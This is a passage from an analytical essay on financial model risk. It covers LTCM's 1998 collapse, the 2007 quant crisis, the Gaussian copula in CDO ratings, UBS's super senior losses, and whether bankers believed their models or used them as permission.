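The usual short explanation is that correlations rose and diversification stopped working. A simple calculation shows how far this goes. For n equal positions, each with volatility σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the volatility of the portfolio is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With 20 positions, this gives a portfolio volatility of 0.58σ at LTCM's assumed correlation of 0.3 and 0.85σ at a correlation of 0.7, an increase of about 46%.

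The model's volatility of 14.5% a year is equivalent to 4.2% a month. Raising it by 46% gives 6.1%, and a loss of 44% is still about seven standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a month that bad should occur less than once in a trillion months. The 14.5% may date from before LTCM returned capital to its investors. If so, the same positions would have been 56% more volatile relative to the remaining capital, and the loss would be about 4.6 standard deviations, or roughly one month in 40,000 years.

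So the individual positions must also have moved much further than the model assumed. For a 44% loss to be a one-in-a-hundred month at a correlation of 0.7, each position would have needed about three times its assumed volatility. This estimate uses the 14.5% figure without the adjustment for returned capital. The US swap spread was about that volatile. It averaged 41 basis points in June and July and 64 in September, a rise of 23. With a standard deviation of 15 basis points a year, a typical change over ten weeks is less than 7.

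Risk managers already knew that volatility and correlation tend to rise together. Loretan and English describe this "correlation breakdown" as a well-known problem and give August 1998 as a recent example. An explanation of LTCM's collapse must therefore account for the size of the moves as well as their timing.

### Short history and the choice of positions

The economist Philippe Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blames the way LTCM measured risk, arguing that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its risks. That history covered five fairly normal years, with few examples of everybody selling at once. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets adds that LTCM had diversified across markets but not across strategies. In most markets, it was betting that the extra return on risky,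 volatile or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

Jorion's other criticism concerns the covariance matrix, a table of every asset's volatility and its correlation with every other asset. A fund can use the matrix both to measure the risk of positions it already holds and to search for the positions with the highest expected return per unit of risk. Using the same matrix for both makes the measured risk too low.

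For example, suppose a fund buys one bond and sells a similar one short, and each has a volatility of 10%. The volatility of the pair is 10% × √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the bonds. This is 3.2% if the correlation is 0.95 and 6.3% if it is 0.80. Suppose many such pairs have a true correlation of 0.80, but a few, by chance, show 0.95 over the past five years. A fund looking for low-risk trades will select those few. If it measures its risk with the same estimated correlations, its estimate will be about half the true figure.

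This is the mechanism behind the third of the four claims, that exposure grows where the model is weakest. Jorion argues that it leads a fund into trades that look like arbitrage in recent data but are really bets against extreme events, similar to selling options. LTCM made some trades of this kind. In 1997 it sold five-year options on stock indexes at prices that implied a volatility of 20% a year or more, although the S&P 500's actual volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years. Options and swap spreads together caused about two-thirds of its losses. Trades with this pattern of returns are commonly described as "picking up nickels in front of a steamroller", a phrase Duarte, Longstaff and Yu quote in a study of such bond strategies.

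LTCM's safety margins offered little protection against this. In the 20-position example, raising every correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the portfolio's estimated risk by 52%, but it adds no extra margin for the positions for which recent history is the least accurate guide.

However, Jorion worked from public information and could not see how the partners chose their trades. MacKenzie's interviews suggest that the matrix mattered less than Jorion's account implies. Meriwether wanted to know why a price gap existed before betting on it, and anyone could find many of the gaps without a model. For example, academics had discussed the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell before LTCM existed.

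### Copied trades

MacKenzie attributes LTCM's losses to imitation rather than to blind faith in its models. LTCM's traders had often built the models themselves and knew their weaknesses, and they set the margins by their own judgement. But other banks and funds had copied so many of LTCM's trades that together they held what he calls a "superportfolio". When some sold, the others lost money and sold too. This is an example of crowding, in which many actors hold similar positions or rely on similar models and therefore fail together.

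The copying had begun in the 1980s, when Meriwether was at Salomon Brothers. Richard Roll, who ran research on mortgage securities at Goldman Sachs, told MacKenzie how less sophisticated traders learned from Meriwether. When these traders saw his group buy a bond that looked only slightly cheap in their own model, they concluded that his model rated it much higher and adjusted theirs until it agreed. Such models can seem to confirm each other independently when they have been fitted to the same trader's opinions.

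LTCM's success increased the pressure on traders elsewhere, whose managers asked them why they could not also make $2 billion a year. In January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in one month from investors LTCM had turned away.

LTCM knew that others held similar trades and that this would create some correlation. Its partners expected other traders to buy when the gaps widened, which would have limited the losses, but most of them sold. Some senior managers lost their nerve, and hedge funds without a three-year lock-up feared that their investors would leave after a loss of 15% or so. Traders at banks had to close positions when they reached their value-at-risk limits. MacKenzie suggests that the new capital rules of 1996 may have added to the selling, but Jorion disputes this in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*.

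To test the idea, MacKenzie looked for markets in which a flight to safety and the selling of copied trades would have different effects. A flight to safety should widen swap spreads everywhere. But traders closing positions like LTCM's should widen them in the United States and Britain, where LTCM had bet on narrower spreads, and narrow them in France, where it had bet on wider ones. In Japan, its positions roughly cancelled out.

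| Country | LTCM gained if the spread | June–July average (basis points) | September average (basis points) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | narrowed | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Britain | narrowed | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| France | widened | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Japan | no net bet | 34 | 41 | 7 |

Index options show a similar pattern. The volatility implied by five-year options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points on the five indexes where LTCM had sold large amounts, and by 4.7 points on Japan's Nikkei, where it had not. Of LTCM's thirteen main positions, all those with available data moved in ways consistent with the superportfolio explanation. Five did not fit a simple flight to safety, and another four may not have.

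MacKenzie also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the attacks on New York and Washington set off another flight to safety. His interviewees estimated that arbitrage traders had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades in 2001 as in 1998. LTCM's successor, JWM Partners, held a similar but much smaller and less leveraged portfolio and roughly broke even that month.

This is good evidence that the losses were concentrated in the trades LTCM held, but weaker evidence for why. The increases in the spreads differ less as percentages of their starting levels, at 56% in the United States and 77% in Britain, compared with 35% in France and 21% in Japan. JWM Partners, whose staff had good reason to prefer imitation as the explanation, supplied the price data. MacKenzie also acknowledges that traders avoiding or betting against LTCM's positions in September would have moved prices in the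 same direction as imitators selling theirs. But the run on LTCM followed the fax of September 2, so it cannot explain the large losses of August 21.

The imitation explanation is compatible with Jorion's criticisms. Five years of data could not show how the positions would behave once many more people held them, because fewer people held them for much of that time. A longer history might have shown the danger of a general flight to safety, but it could not have measured the crowding, which was new and partly caused by LTCM's own success.

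### Leverage and the trust of lenders

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets saw excessive leverage as the main lesson of the case. MacKenzie calls this almost true by definition, since an unleveraged fund would have survived, and compares it to explaining a plane crash by saying that the plane was no longer on the ground. He means that leverage made LTCM vulnerable but did not cause the price moves.

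But LTCM chose how much leverage to use, and the $2.7 billion it returned shows roughly how much that choice mattered. The fund's capital fell from $4.8 billion in January to about $400 million in September, a loss of $4.4 billion. If it had kept the $2.7 billion and lost the same amount, it would have had about $3.1 billion left, and its August loss would have been 26% instead of 44%. Its banks might then have been less frightened, which would have made the September losses smaller too.

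LTCM could reach this leverage because its lenders allowed it. Some asked for no initial margin, which removed the cap that a haircut normally puts on borrowing. Many accepted balance sheets that revealed little about the fund's risks, partly because of its partners' stature and record. GAO concluded that the banks had failed to enforce their own standards. Federal regulators blamed this on a long period of prosperity, competition for hedge-fund business and too much reliance on the partners' reputations. Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official who discussed the findings of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets before Congress, spoke of "excessive confidence in LTCM's management".

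The lenders' trust in the partners, who had an excellent record, probably raised the stakes more than any other trust involved. The partners knew the model's weaknesses and added margins for them. The lenders mostly knew the fund's results, and each saw only its own dealings with the fund.

### August 2007

Crowding caused a similar episode in the stock market nine years later. During the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that traded using computer models suffered record losses, while the market as a whole barely moved during the first two days of losses. These funds bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, which should have protected them from general market moves. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

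The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, betting that the differences will partly reverse. From Tuesday to Thursday the strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, a total of 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns. On Friday it gained 5.92%, and for the whole week it lost only 0.43%.

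How much a fund lost in those three days depended on its leverage. At 8 to 1 by the regulatory measure, which counts both purchases and short sales, its returns would have been four times the simulated ones. It would have lost 27% of its capital in three days, but less than 2% over the week if it had kept its positions. If it had halved them on Thursday evening, it would have recovered only half as much on Friday and lost about 14% over the week. Many funds did reduce their positions during the week, which added to the losses and meant they missed part of the recovery.

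Khandani and Lo infer from this pattern that someone had to sell at least one large portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales pushed prices against funds with similar portfolios, and those with the most overlap lost the most. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into the same trades. To keep offering investors the returns they expected, funds had to use more leverage, which made them more vulnerable. LTCM had also raised its leverage when its returns were falling.

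The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, so a test on that crisis would have been reassuring. Khandani and Lo called their explanation tentative because they could not see the funds' actual trades. Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transactions data in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* and found that the trouble had begun in July. They also identified a first wave of selling on August 1 and traced part of the losses to a sudden withdrawal of the traders who normally buy when others need to sell.

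## The Gaussian copula and the top ratings given to mortgage-backed debt

Investors in mortgage-backed debt relied on credit ratings, much as LTCM's lenders had relied on its partners' reputation. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch assign these ratings according to how likely the debt is to default. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that about 60% of structured products, which are securities made by pooling and slicing other debt, had the top rating, AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate issues. To rate a slice of a pool, an agency has to estimate how likely the loans in it are to default together, and the agencies used the Gaussian copula to do this for CDOs.

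### Pooling and tranches

Suppose a bank has two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The bank pools them and sells two claims, or tranches, on the pool. The junior tranche absorbs the first $1 of losses, so it pays nothing if either bond defaults. The senior tranche loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is 1%, while the junior tranche has a 19% chance of paying nothing. Pooling has not changed the total risk, but the senior tranche is a tenth as likely to default as either bond.

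With three bonds and three tranches, the chances of default are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the claims are safer than the bonds behind them. The bank can also reuse the junior tranches. If it pools two that each have a 19% chance of default, taken from separate pairs of bonds, and slices the pool, the new senior tranche has a 3.6% chance of default.

All of this depends on correlation. If the two original bonds always default together, the senior tranche is as risky as they are.

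American home loans went through this process twice. Banks first pooled mortgages, many of them subprime loans to people with poor credit histories, and sold mortgage bonds in tranches. They then put middling tranches from many such pools, often rated BBB, into a CDO and divided it into new tranches, most of which were rated AAA. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that CDOs made from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

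*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how the rating agencies worked in two steps, with a separate team for each. One team rated the mortgage bonds using records of past defaults. For subprime loans, these records covered only a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. The CDO team took those ratings as given and analyzed the mortgage bonds in much the same way as corporate debt. The copula was used in this second step, not in estimating how many homeowners would stop paying.

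### The one-factor model

The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek developed the first version of the Gaussian copula model between 1987 and 1991, for a firm that wanted banks to swap loans with each other. He had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, so he used the most familiar mathematical structure, the normal distribution. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model's history from Vasicek's version onward.

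In the simplest version, each borrower i has a score:

X_i = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i

M is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Z_i is luck specific to borrower i. These are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights give each score this same distribution, and any two scores have a correlation of ρ. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold. For a default probability of p, the threshold is N⁻¹(p), where N is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If p is 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

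Now suppose that M is known. The borrower defaults if Z_i is less than (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ), and the probability of that is

p(M) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ) )

Once M is fixed, borrowers differ only in their private luck, which is independent across borrowers. In a pool of thousands of similar loans, this luck averages out, so the share of the pool that defaults is almost exactly p(M). With p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, this share is 4.1% when the economy is average (M = 0) and 14.3% when M is two standard deviations below average. Raising the correlation ρ to 0.3 lowers the share to 2.5% in the average economy and raises it to 25.6% in the bad one.

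The default share exceeds some level x whenever M is low enough. Setting p(M) equal to x and solving for M gives the cutoff, and the chance that M falls below it is

P(share > x) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · N⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

Suppose a tranche loses money when more than 15% of the pool defaults. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, the top of the fraction is −1.645 + 0.983, or −0.662. Dividing by 0.316 gives a cutoff of −2.09, and M falls below this 1.8% of the time. Changing either input has a large effect:

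| Default probability | Correlation | Chance that more than 15% of the pool defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 17% |

Tripling the correlation makes a loss about four times as likely, but doubling the default probability makes it more than nine times as likely. An error in estimating default probabilities, the first step of the rating, could therefore do more damage than an error in the copula.

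Higher correlation also moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the average loss. When ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in this example, the chance that less than 1% of the pool defaults rises from 4% to 29%. This benefits the owner of the junior tranche, who bears the losses from the first few defaults.

### What Li added

Vasicek's model covers a single period and shows only whether a borrower defaults in it. In 2000 David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training, published a version that also models when each borrower defaults. He took the idea from research on annuities for married couples. The death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, but insurers had assumed that the two deaths were independent. The researchers used a copula to link the two lifetimes, which lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li used a copula in the same way to link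 the times at which companies default.

For two borrowers A and B, his formula for the chance that both default within a year is

Pr(T_A < 1, T_B < 1) = Φ₂( Φ⁻¹(F_A(1)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(1)), γ )

T is the time until default, F(1) is each borrower's chance of defaulting within the year, Φ (the same function as N above) is the normal distribution, Φ₂ is its two-variable version, and γ is the correlation. The two borrowers described earlier each have a 5% chance of default. The chance that both default is 0.25% with no correlation and about 0.7% when γ is 0.3.

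Many other copulas exist, and the choice matters most for rare events. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3, if one of these borrowers defaults, the other's chance of default rises from 5% to about 14%. For two very safe borrowers, each with a 0.1% chance of default, it rises only to about 1.5%. The link between borrowers weakens as defaults become rarer, which is dangerous in a model of top-rated debt. Banks and agencies preferred the Gaussian version partly because it was familiar and easy to program.

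### Rating the second layer

Standard & Poor's introduced its copula software, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. It simulated 100,000 scenarios on an ordinary computer in about two and a half minutes. Standard & Poor's set the correlation between mortgage bonds of the same type at 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. This choice was largely a judgement, because there was little data to estimate the correlation from.

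The one-factor model shows why mortgage bonds should not be treated like companies. A tranche of a very large pool loses money exactly when M falls below the tranche's cutoff, which is −2.09 in the example above. If many similar pools depend on the same economy, their tranches all lose money together. The first round of pooling has already averaged out the homeowners' individual risks, so pooling the bonds again adds almost no diversification, and the correlation between them should be close to 1.

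Suppose a CDO holds many BBB mortgage bonds, each with a 2% chance of default over five years. Its top tranche, which makes up 65% of the CDO, loses money only if more than 35% of the bonds default. If the correlation is assumed to be 0.3, the tranche has a 0.08% chance of a loss. That is low enough for this share of the BBB debt to be rated AAA, since AAA companies in Fitch's records had defaulted at a rate of about 0.02% a year, or 0.1% over five years. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a loss is 2.1%, about the same as the chance that any one of the BBB bonds defaults.

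Banks could download the rating agencies' software and check a planned CDO before submitting it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding bonds that still allowed large AAA tranches. A bond usually yields more than others with the same rating because investors consider it riskier, so these programs were in effect searching for bonds whose ratings were too high. Jorion described the same selection problem at LTCM, but here the people running the search knew what they were looking for.

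### How re-pooling magnifies errors

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and repaid half its value if it defaulted. The correlation between defaults was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, had a 2.07% chance of default, and got the lowest investment-grade rating, in the BBB range. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced that pool the same way. The new middle and senior tranches were both rated AAA.

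Next they changed the assumptions about the original bonds and rated the tranches again. (The table leaves out plus and minus signs.)

| Tranche | Original rating | Default probability 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% | Correlation 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first round | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| Middle, re-pooled | AAA | BBB | below the scale | below the scale | B | C |
| Senior, re-pooled | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

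At a default probability of 10%, the senior tranche from the first round of pooling loses only 0.01% of its expected payoff, while the re-pooled middle tranche loses half. The re-pooled senior tranche keeps its AAA rating up to a default probability of 10% but falls to B by 12.5%, so an analyst who tested it against a doubling of defaults would have found nothing wrong.

The numbers do not represent any particular market. The correlations are also not directly comparable with the ρ used above. The 0.20 seems to be √ρ, the weight on the shared factor, because the default rates reported for the tranches match a ρ of about 0.04. Assuming zero correlation between pools makes the re-pooled tranches look safer than real ones, since a nationwide fall in house prices affects every mortgage pool.

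Coval and colleagues also point out that a rating measures how much an investor should expect to lose, but not whether the loss is likely to come in good or bad economic times. A highly rated company can fail in a good year because of fraud or a bad product, but a senior tranche of a large pool fails only in a severe slump, when other senior tranches are failing and the owner's other investments are doing badly. Owning a hundred AAA tranches therefore offers much less protection than owning the debt of a hundred AAA companies, and investors should demand a higher return on the tranches.

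### The correlation crisis of May 2005

Problems with the copula appeared two years before the mortgage losses, in the market for CDOs based on corporate debt. Traders there worked backwards from a tranche's market price to the correlation that would reproduce it in the model, and then traded on that correlation.

Investment banks had sold clients many contracts that imitated the middle tranches of CDOs. In effect, the clients were insuring the banks against losses on those tranches, and the banks now had more of this insurance than they wanted. They sold some to hedge funds, which paid for it by selling insurance on the junior tranches of similar pools. That brought in more than the first insurance cost. The hedge funds used the copula to size the two positions so that, if companies' creditworthiness changed generally, the gain on one would offset the loss on the other.

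On May 5, 2005, Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk status. The economy was otherwise healthy, so the downgrades raised the risk that one or two companies would fail, which would hurt the junior tranches and barely affect the middle ones. One large hedge fund then apparently closed its positions, according to people interviewed by MacKenzie and Spears. To do so, it had to buy insurance on the junior tranches and sell it on the middle ones, which moved both prices against every fund with the same trade. Other funds then began to close their positions too. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily. On some days the standard version of the copula stopped working because no correlation value could reproduce the market prices.

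This was crowding, as at LTCM, and it showed that a position could be perfectly hedged according to the model and still lose a lot of money. But it was a poor warning of what happened in 2007. The hedge funds lost money because implied correlation on the junior tranches fell, while owners of senior mortgage CDOs later lost money because so many mortgages failed at once. No famous firm collapsed in 2005, the press hardly covered the episode, and banks kept modelling CDOs in much the same way.

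### How UBS came to hold so much AAA debt

A AAA rating increased exposure partly through the value-at-risk (VaR) rules described earlier. Those rules stop limiting a position as the asset's unit VaR approaches zero. UBS's largest single loss came from super senior tranches that it treated as having no effect on VaR.

UBS published an account of its write-downs in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the account summarized a longer report to the regulator, which the bank's general counsel and internal auditors had prepared with outside lawyers and accountants. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission made its own inquiries and confirmed the conclusions, which matters because a bank has reasons to play down its own failures.

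UBS built its first large holding of American asset-backed debt as a precaution. Its treasury unit kept a reserve of assets to sell quickly if the bank needed cash, much of it in Japanese government bonds. According to the UBS report quoted in Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, the bank's risk controllers downgraded Japan in late 2002 or early 2003, and the unit set up a portfolio of asset-backed securities instead. The securities were rated AAA and AA, and the portfolio grew to between $25 billion and $30 billion, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*. UBS assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price, but it could not, and it wrote down $1.99 billion on the reserve.

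UBS could also borrow cheaply because of its AA+ rating. It used this funding to hold the super senior tranches, bought hedges against the small remaining risk, and recorded the thin profit immediately. Some hedges covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a tranche's value, but senior managers received totals net of hedges, so even these positions disappeared from the totals once hedged. UBS's write-downs came to about 43% of its super senior holdings.

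UBS also hedged with insurance from specialist bond insurers. These firms had insured many CDOs, so they became more likely to fail when CDOs lost value, which was when UBS would need them to pay. UBS did not take this into account. Its managers even believed that completing a CDO made the bank safer, because the finished tranches were hedged, unlike the mortgage bonds waiting to go into one.

UBS is better evidence than LTCM that a low risk estimate can increase exposure, because UBS was refusing other risks at the same time. From 2004 until the crisis, its cautious leaders repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and rejected deals to finance heavily indebted companies. After losing money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank had preferred securities it thought it could sell. If an appetite for risk had been the main cause, UBS would probably have approved more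 of the openly risky deals. But UBS was not cautious everywhere. It had set up a unit, Dillon Read Capital Management, for wealthy clients who wanted more risk. The unit had no large super senior positions, but its strategies produced about 22% of the bank's total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

UBS also relied on the AAA rating more than its history justified. AAA companies and governments had very rarely defaulted, and UBS applied that record to CDO tranches, which had existed in large numbers for only a few years and had never been through a national fall in house prices. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission says the two kinds of AAA differed because, in a falling market, losses can suddenly and quickly wipe out the tranches below a super senior one. UBS's internal auditors had mentioned this to a risk committee after losses at Dillon Read. The committee asked for an analysis of the investment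 bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

UBS added more super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, although some competitors had been cutting back since the third quarter of 2006. Its own analysts had published a good deal of evidence that subprime loans were getting worse, but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. UBS had considered harsher assumptions for its risk models and discarded them as unrealistic. The managers in charge thought about asking for higher limits and were confident that they could sell $50 billion of the tranches at short notice if they had to. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank later concluded that the investment bank's dependence on value-at-risk had been "inappropriate".

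### How the AAA tranches performed

The BBB mortgage bonds failed almost completely. An index of twenty such bonds, made from subprime mortgages issued in the first half of 2007, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. A CDO made from bonds like these had very little left to pay anyone, including the owners of its AAA tranches. Of 30 AAA tranches from CDOs of asset-backed securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, the rating agencies cut 27 to junk. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of all the tranches it had originally rated AAA in CDOs of this type.

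Most of the AAA ratings that failed badly came from the second round of pooling. The AAA tranches from the first round did much better. Moody's expected only about 4% of AAA subprime mortgage bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 to suffer losses. This fits the simulation, in which the first-round senior tranche lost almost nothing even when defaults doubled.

*Collateral damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified a fairly small number of these CDOs, 727, that traded publicly. But banks and insurers wrote down $218 billion on CDOs made from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, out of $520 billion in crisis write-downs listed in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009). Four firms accounted for just over half of the $218 billion: Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Towards the end of the boom, the business depended on banks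 such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS keeping the super senior tranches of the CDOs they made, which left them with much of the tail risk.

### Did the formula cause the crisis?

Salmon (2009), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, argued that Li's Gaussian copula formula had been "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses". Defaults are rare, so there had been no good way to measure how likely thousands of borrowers were to default together. In place of the missing data, Li used the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, and he reduced the problem to one correlation number. Agencies and banks could then turn almost anything into AAA debt, and the CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006. But the swaps had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared, so the correlations were low until house prices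 fell, when they jumped.

MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people in or around this market, including 29 modellers, many of whom privately disliked the copula. Their history contradicts Salmon on several points. The agencies rated CDOs mostly with single-period models like Vasicek's. Standard & Poor's adopted a version of Li's model only in December 2005, and Fitch kept its older one. The agencies based their correlations for mortgage CDOs largely on judgement, not on swap prices. The people who used Li's approach every day worked in the derivatives departments of investment banks, mainly on corporate debt. Some of them lost around a billion dollars, but destroying a global bank takes a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion, and losses of that size came from mortgage CDOs.

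Salmon was therefore wrong about Li, but partly right about the Gaussian copula. MacKenzie and Spears accept that the agencies' versions of it helped to cause the crisis, in combination with the two-step rating process and default estimates from good years. A CDO's losses depended mainly on how many mortgages failed. When BBB mortgage bonds are worth 5 cents on the dollar, the AAA tranche of a CDO built from them loses money whatever correlation the agency assumed. But the assumed correlation helped to determine how many such CDOs banks could build. If the agencies had assumed a correlation close to 1, a pool of BBB bonds would have produced hardly any AAA debt, and banks would have had little reason to build CDOs from them.

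The formula may have had even less influence on the ratings than this suggests. Griffin and Tang compared the AAA ratings that one agency gave to CDOs with the results of the agency's own model, and found that the agency had often made adjustments in the issuer's favor. The adjustments tended to be larger where the model supported a smaller AAA tranche, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later did worse. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA. If the agency had followed its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. A stricter copula might have led to larger adjustments rather than lower ratings.

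## Whether bankers believed their models or used them as permission

A rating agency that adjusted its own model's results in the issuers' favor was not simply obeying the model. UBS, by contrast, seems to have thought that its AAA tranches really were safe. Both cases involve trust in a model, but "trust" can mean at least three things:

- **Belief:** a person thinks the model's results are roughly true.
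- **Reliance:** a person uses the results at work, for example to set a price, whatever they think of them.
- **Authority:** an organization accepts the results as sufficient grounds for a decision, such as approving a trade or paying a bonus.

A banker can easily use a model as permission without believing it. A loan officer may think that credit scores are a poor guide to who repays, but look up the score because the form requires it and get the loan approved because the score is above 700.

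Teaching bankers about a model's weaknesses should reduce the extra risk-taking if they took the risks because they believed the model. If they were using the model as permission, the trades would still go through even if everyone involved knew its weaknesses.

### Modellers who disliked the copula and kept using it

Interviews after a crisis are poor evidence of what people believed before it, because few people like to admit they were fooled. MacKenzie and Spears therefore gave most weight to the interviews they had done with modellers before the mortgage losses. They had only eight of these, and five included an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were negative. One of these critics had a rival model to promote, but the other three had helped develop the copula. The fifth, a junior modeller at a hedge fund, liked its flexibility and speed but said it underestimated extreme events.

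A common complaint about the copula was that no single correlation reproduced the prices of all the tranches of a CDO. If the model were right, one correlation would have been enough, because correlation is a property of the loans in the pool. Matching the price of the safest tranche always required a higher correlation than matching the prices of the middle ones. Modellers could match every price by using a different correlation for each tranche, but this contradicted the model's assumptions.

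They also complained that the copula gave a price without a way to enforce it. The standard theory of options derives a price from a trading strategy that would reproduce the option's payoff, so a trader who sees a different price in the market can profit from the gap. The copula's prices had no such strategy behind them. One modeller agreed with colleagues who called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

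Others were less skeptical. After hedges based on the copula failed in May 2005, a banker told the *Financial Times* that "people thought the models were almost infallible". One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees rejected this account in January 2007, saying that no trader was stupid enough to think such a hedge would hold if correlations changed. But all eight early interviews took place after May 2005, so some of the doubts may have arisen only after the hedges failed.

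Until about 2005, modellers had no good alternative to the copula. Several appeared over the next few years, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that had switched. Banks kept the copula partly because traders used it to communicate with each other. Two traders could agree on an implied correlation of 12% in the evening and work out the price the next morning from wherever the market had moved. The copula was also a good guide to the next day's prices as long as everybody else used it. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed the version that became the market standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, because other banks were using it.

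So these modellers relied on the copula although they didn't much believe in it, which was sensible for each of them given what everyone else was doing.

### Booking profit on the first day of a trade

The copula also affected bonuses. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year product for $100 million and uses its model to value its promised payments at $95 million. If the accountants recognize the $5 million difference as profit on the day of the sale, all of it counts towards the trader's bonus for that year. Bankers call profit recognized this way Day 1 P&L (profit and loss). If the payments eventually total $103 million, the bank will have lost $3 million on the trade after paying a bonus based on a $5 million profit. If the accountants instead spread the profit over the life of the trade, the trader gets credit for only $500,000 a year and will probably have left the bank before the ten years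 are up.

The gap between price and value could be much larger than this. One interviewee recalled that in the early years, traders sold deals at 100 cents on the dollar when their bank's own system valued them at about 70, and that a single trade could produce $20 million of profit.

The energy company Enron had booked profits like these indiscriminately. After it went bankrupt in 2001, auditors and regulators became stricter. A bank that wanted to book Day 1 P&L then had to satisfy them on two points.

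1. **The inputs had to be observable.** Nobody can directly observe the correlation between two companies' defaults. But banks had begun to trade standardized CDO tranches, and auditors accepted the correlations implied by their prices as observed, partly because the copula was the market standard.
2. **The profit had to be reasonably certain.** This meant that the trade had to be hedged, and the right size for a hedge depends on the model. If the copula called for a $40 million hedge and a better model called for $60 million, a trader who followed the better model would appear to have $20 million of unexplained risk. Risk controllers almost always used the copula, and they could stop a trader from trading.

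Banks also checked their valuations against each other. Each month a service called Totem sent trading desks a set of imaginary CDOs to price, then showed them the other desks' prices anonymously. Accountants were satisfied if their bank's prices were close to the average. The comparison could reveal one desk's unusual prices, but not a mistake that the whole market shared.

One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that someone who invented a much better model would have hedges that were correct but looked wrong. As long as other banks set prices with the copula, the position could lose money for years, and the inventor would have left the bank long before being proved right. The same modeller said that a model's main role in an investment bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L", and that without one, the traders would leave for competitors.

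The copula had authority even though neither the accountants nor the traders needed to believe that it described defaults correctly. The accountants only had to establish that the bank had used the accepted method, and the traders had a strong interest in getting the accountants' approval.

However, the departments that used the copula in this way traded mostly corporate debt. Other departments often handled the far more damaging mortgage CDOs, and they did little analysis beyond checking that a CDO would get the ratings they wanted. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had none of its own. The best evidence that bankers doubted their models therefore comes from people whose trades did less of the damage.

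Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It estimated default probabilities and correlations for mortgage CDOs from market prices, while other banks used records of past defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that this helped Goldman get out of the subprime market from late 2006, but lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved. If they are right, the quality of the model mattered too, at least in a bank prepared to act on it.

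### What securitization managers did with their own money

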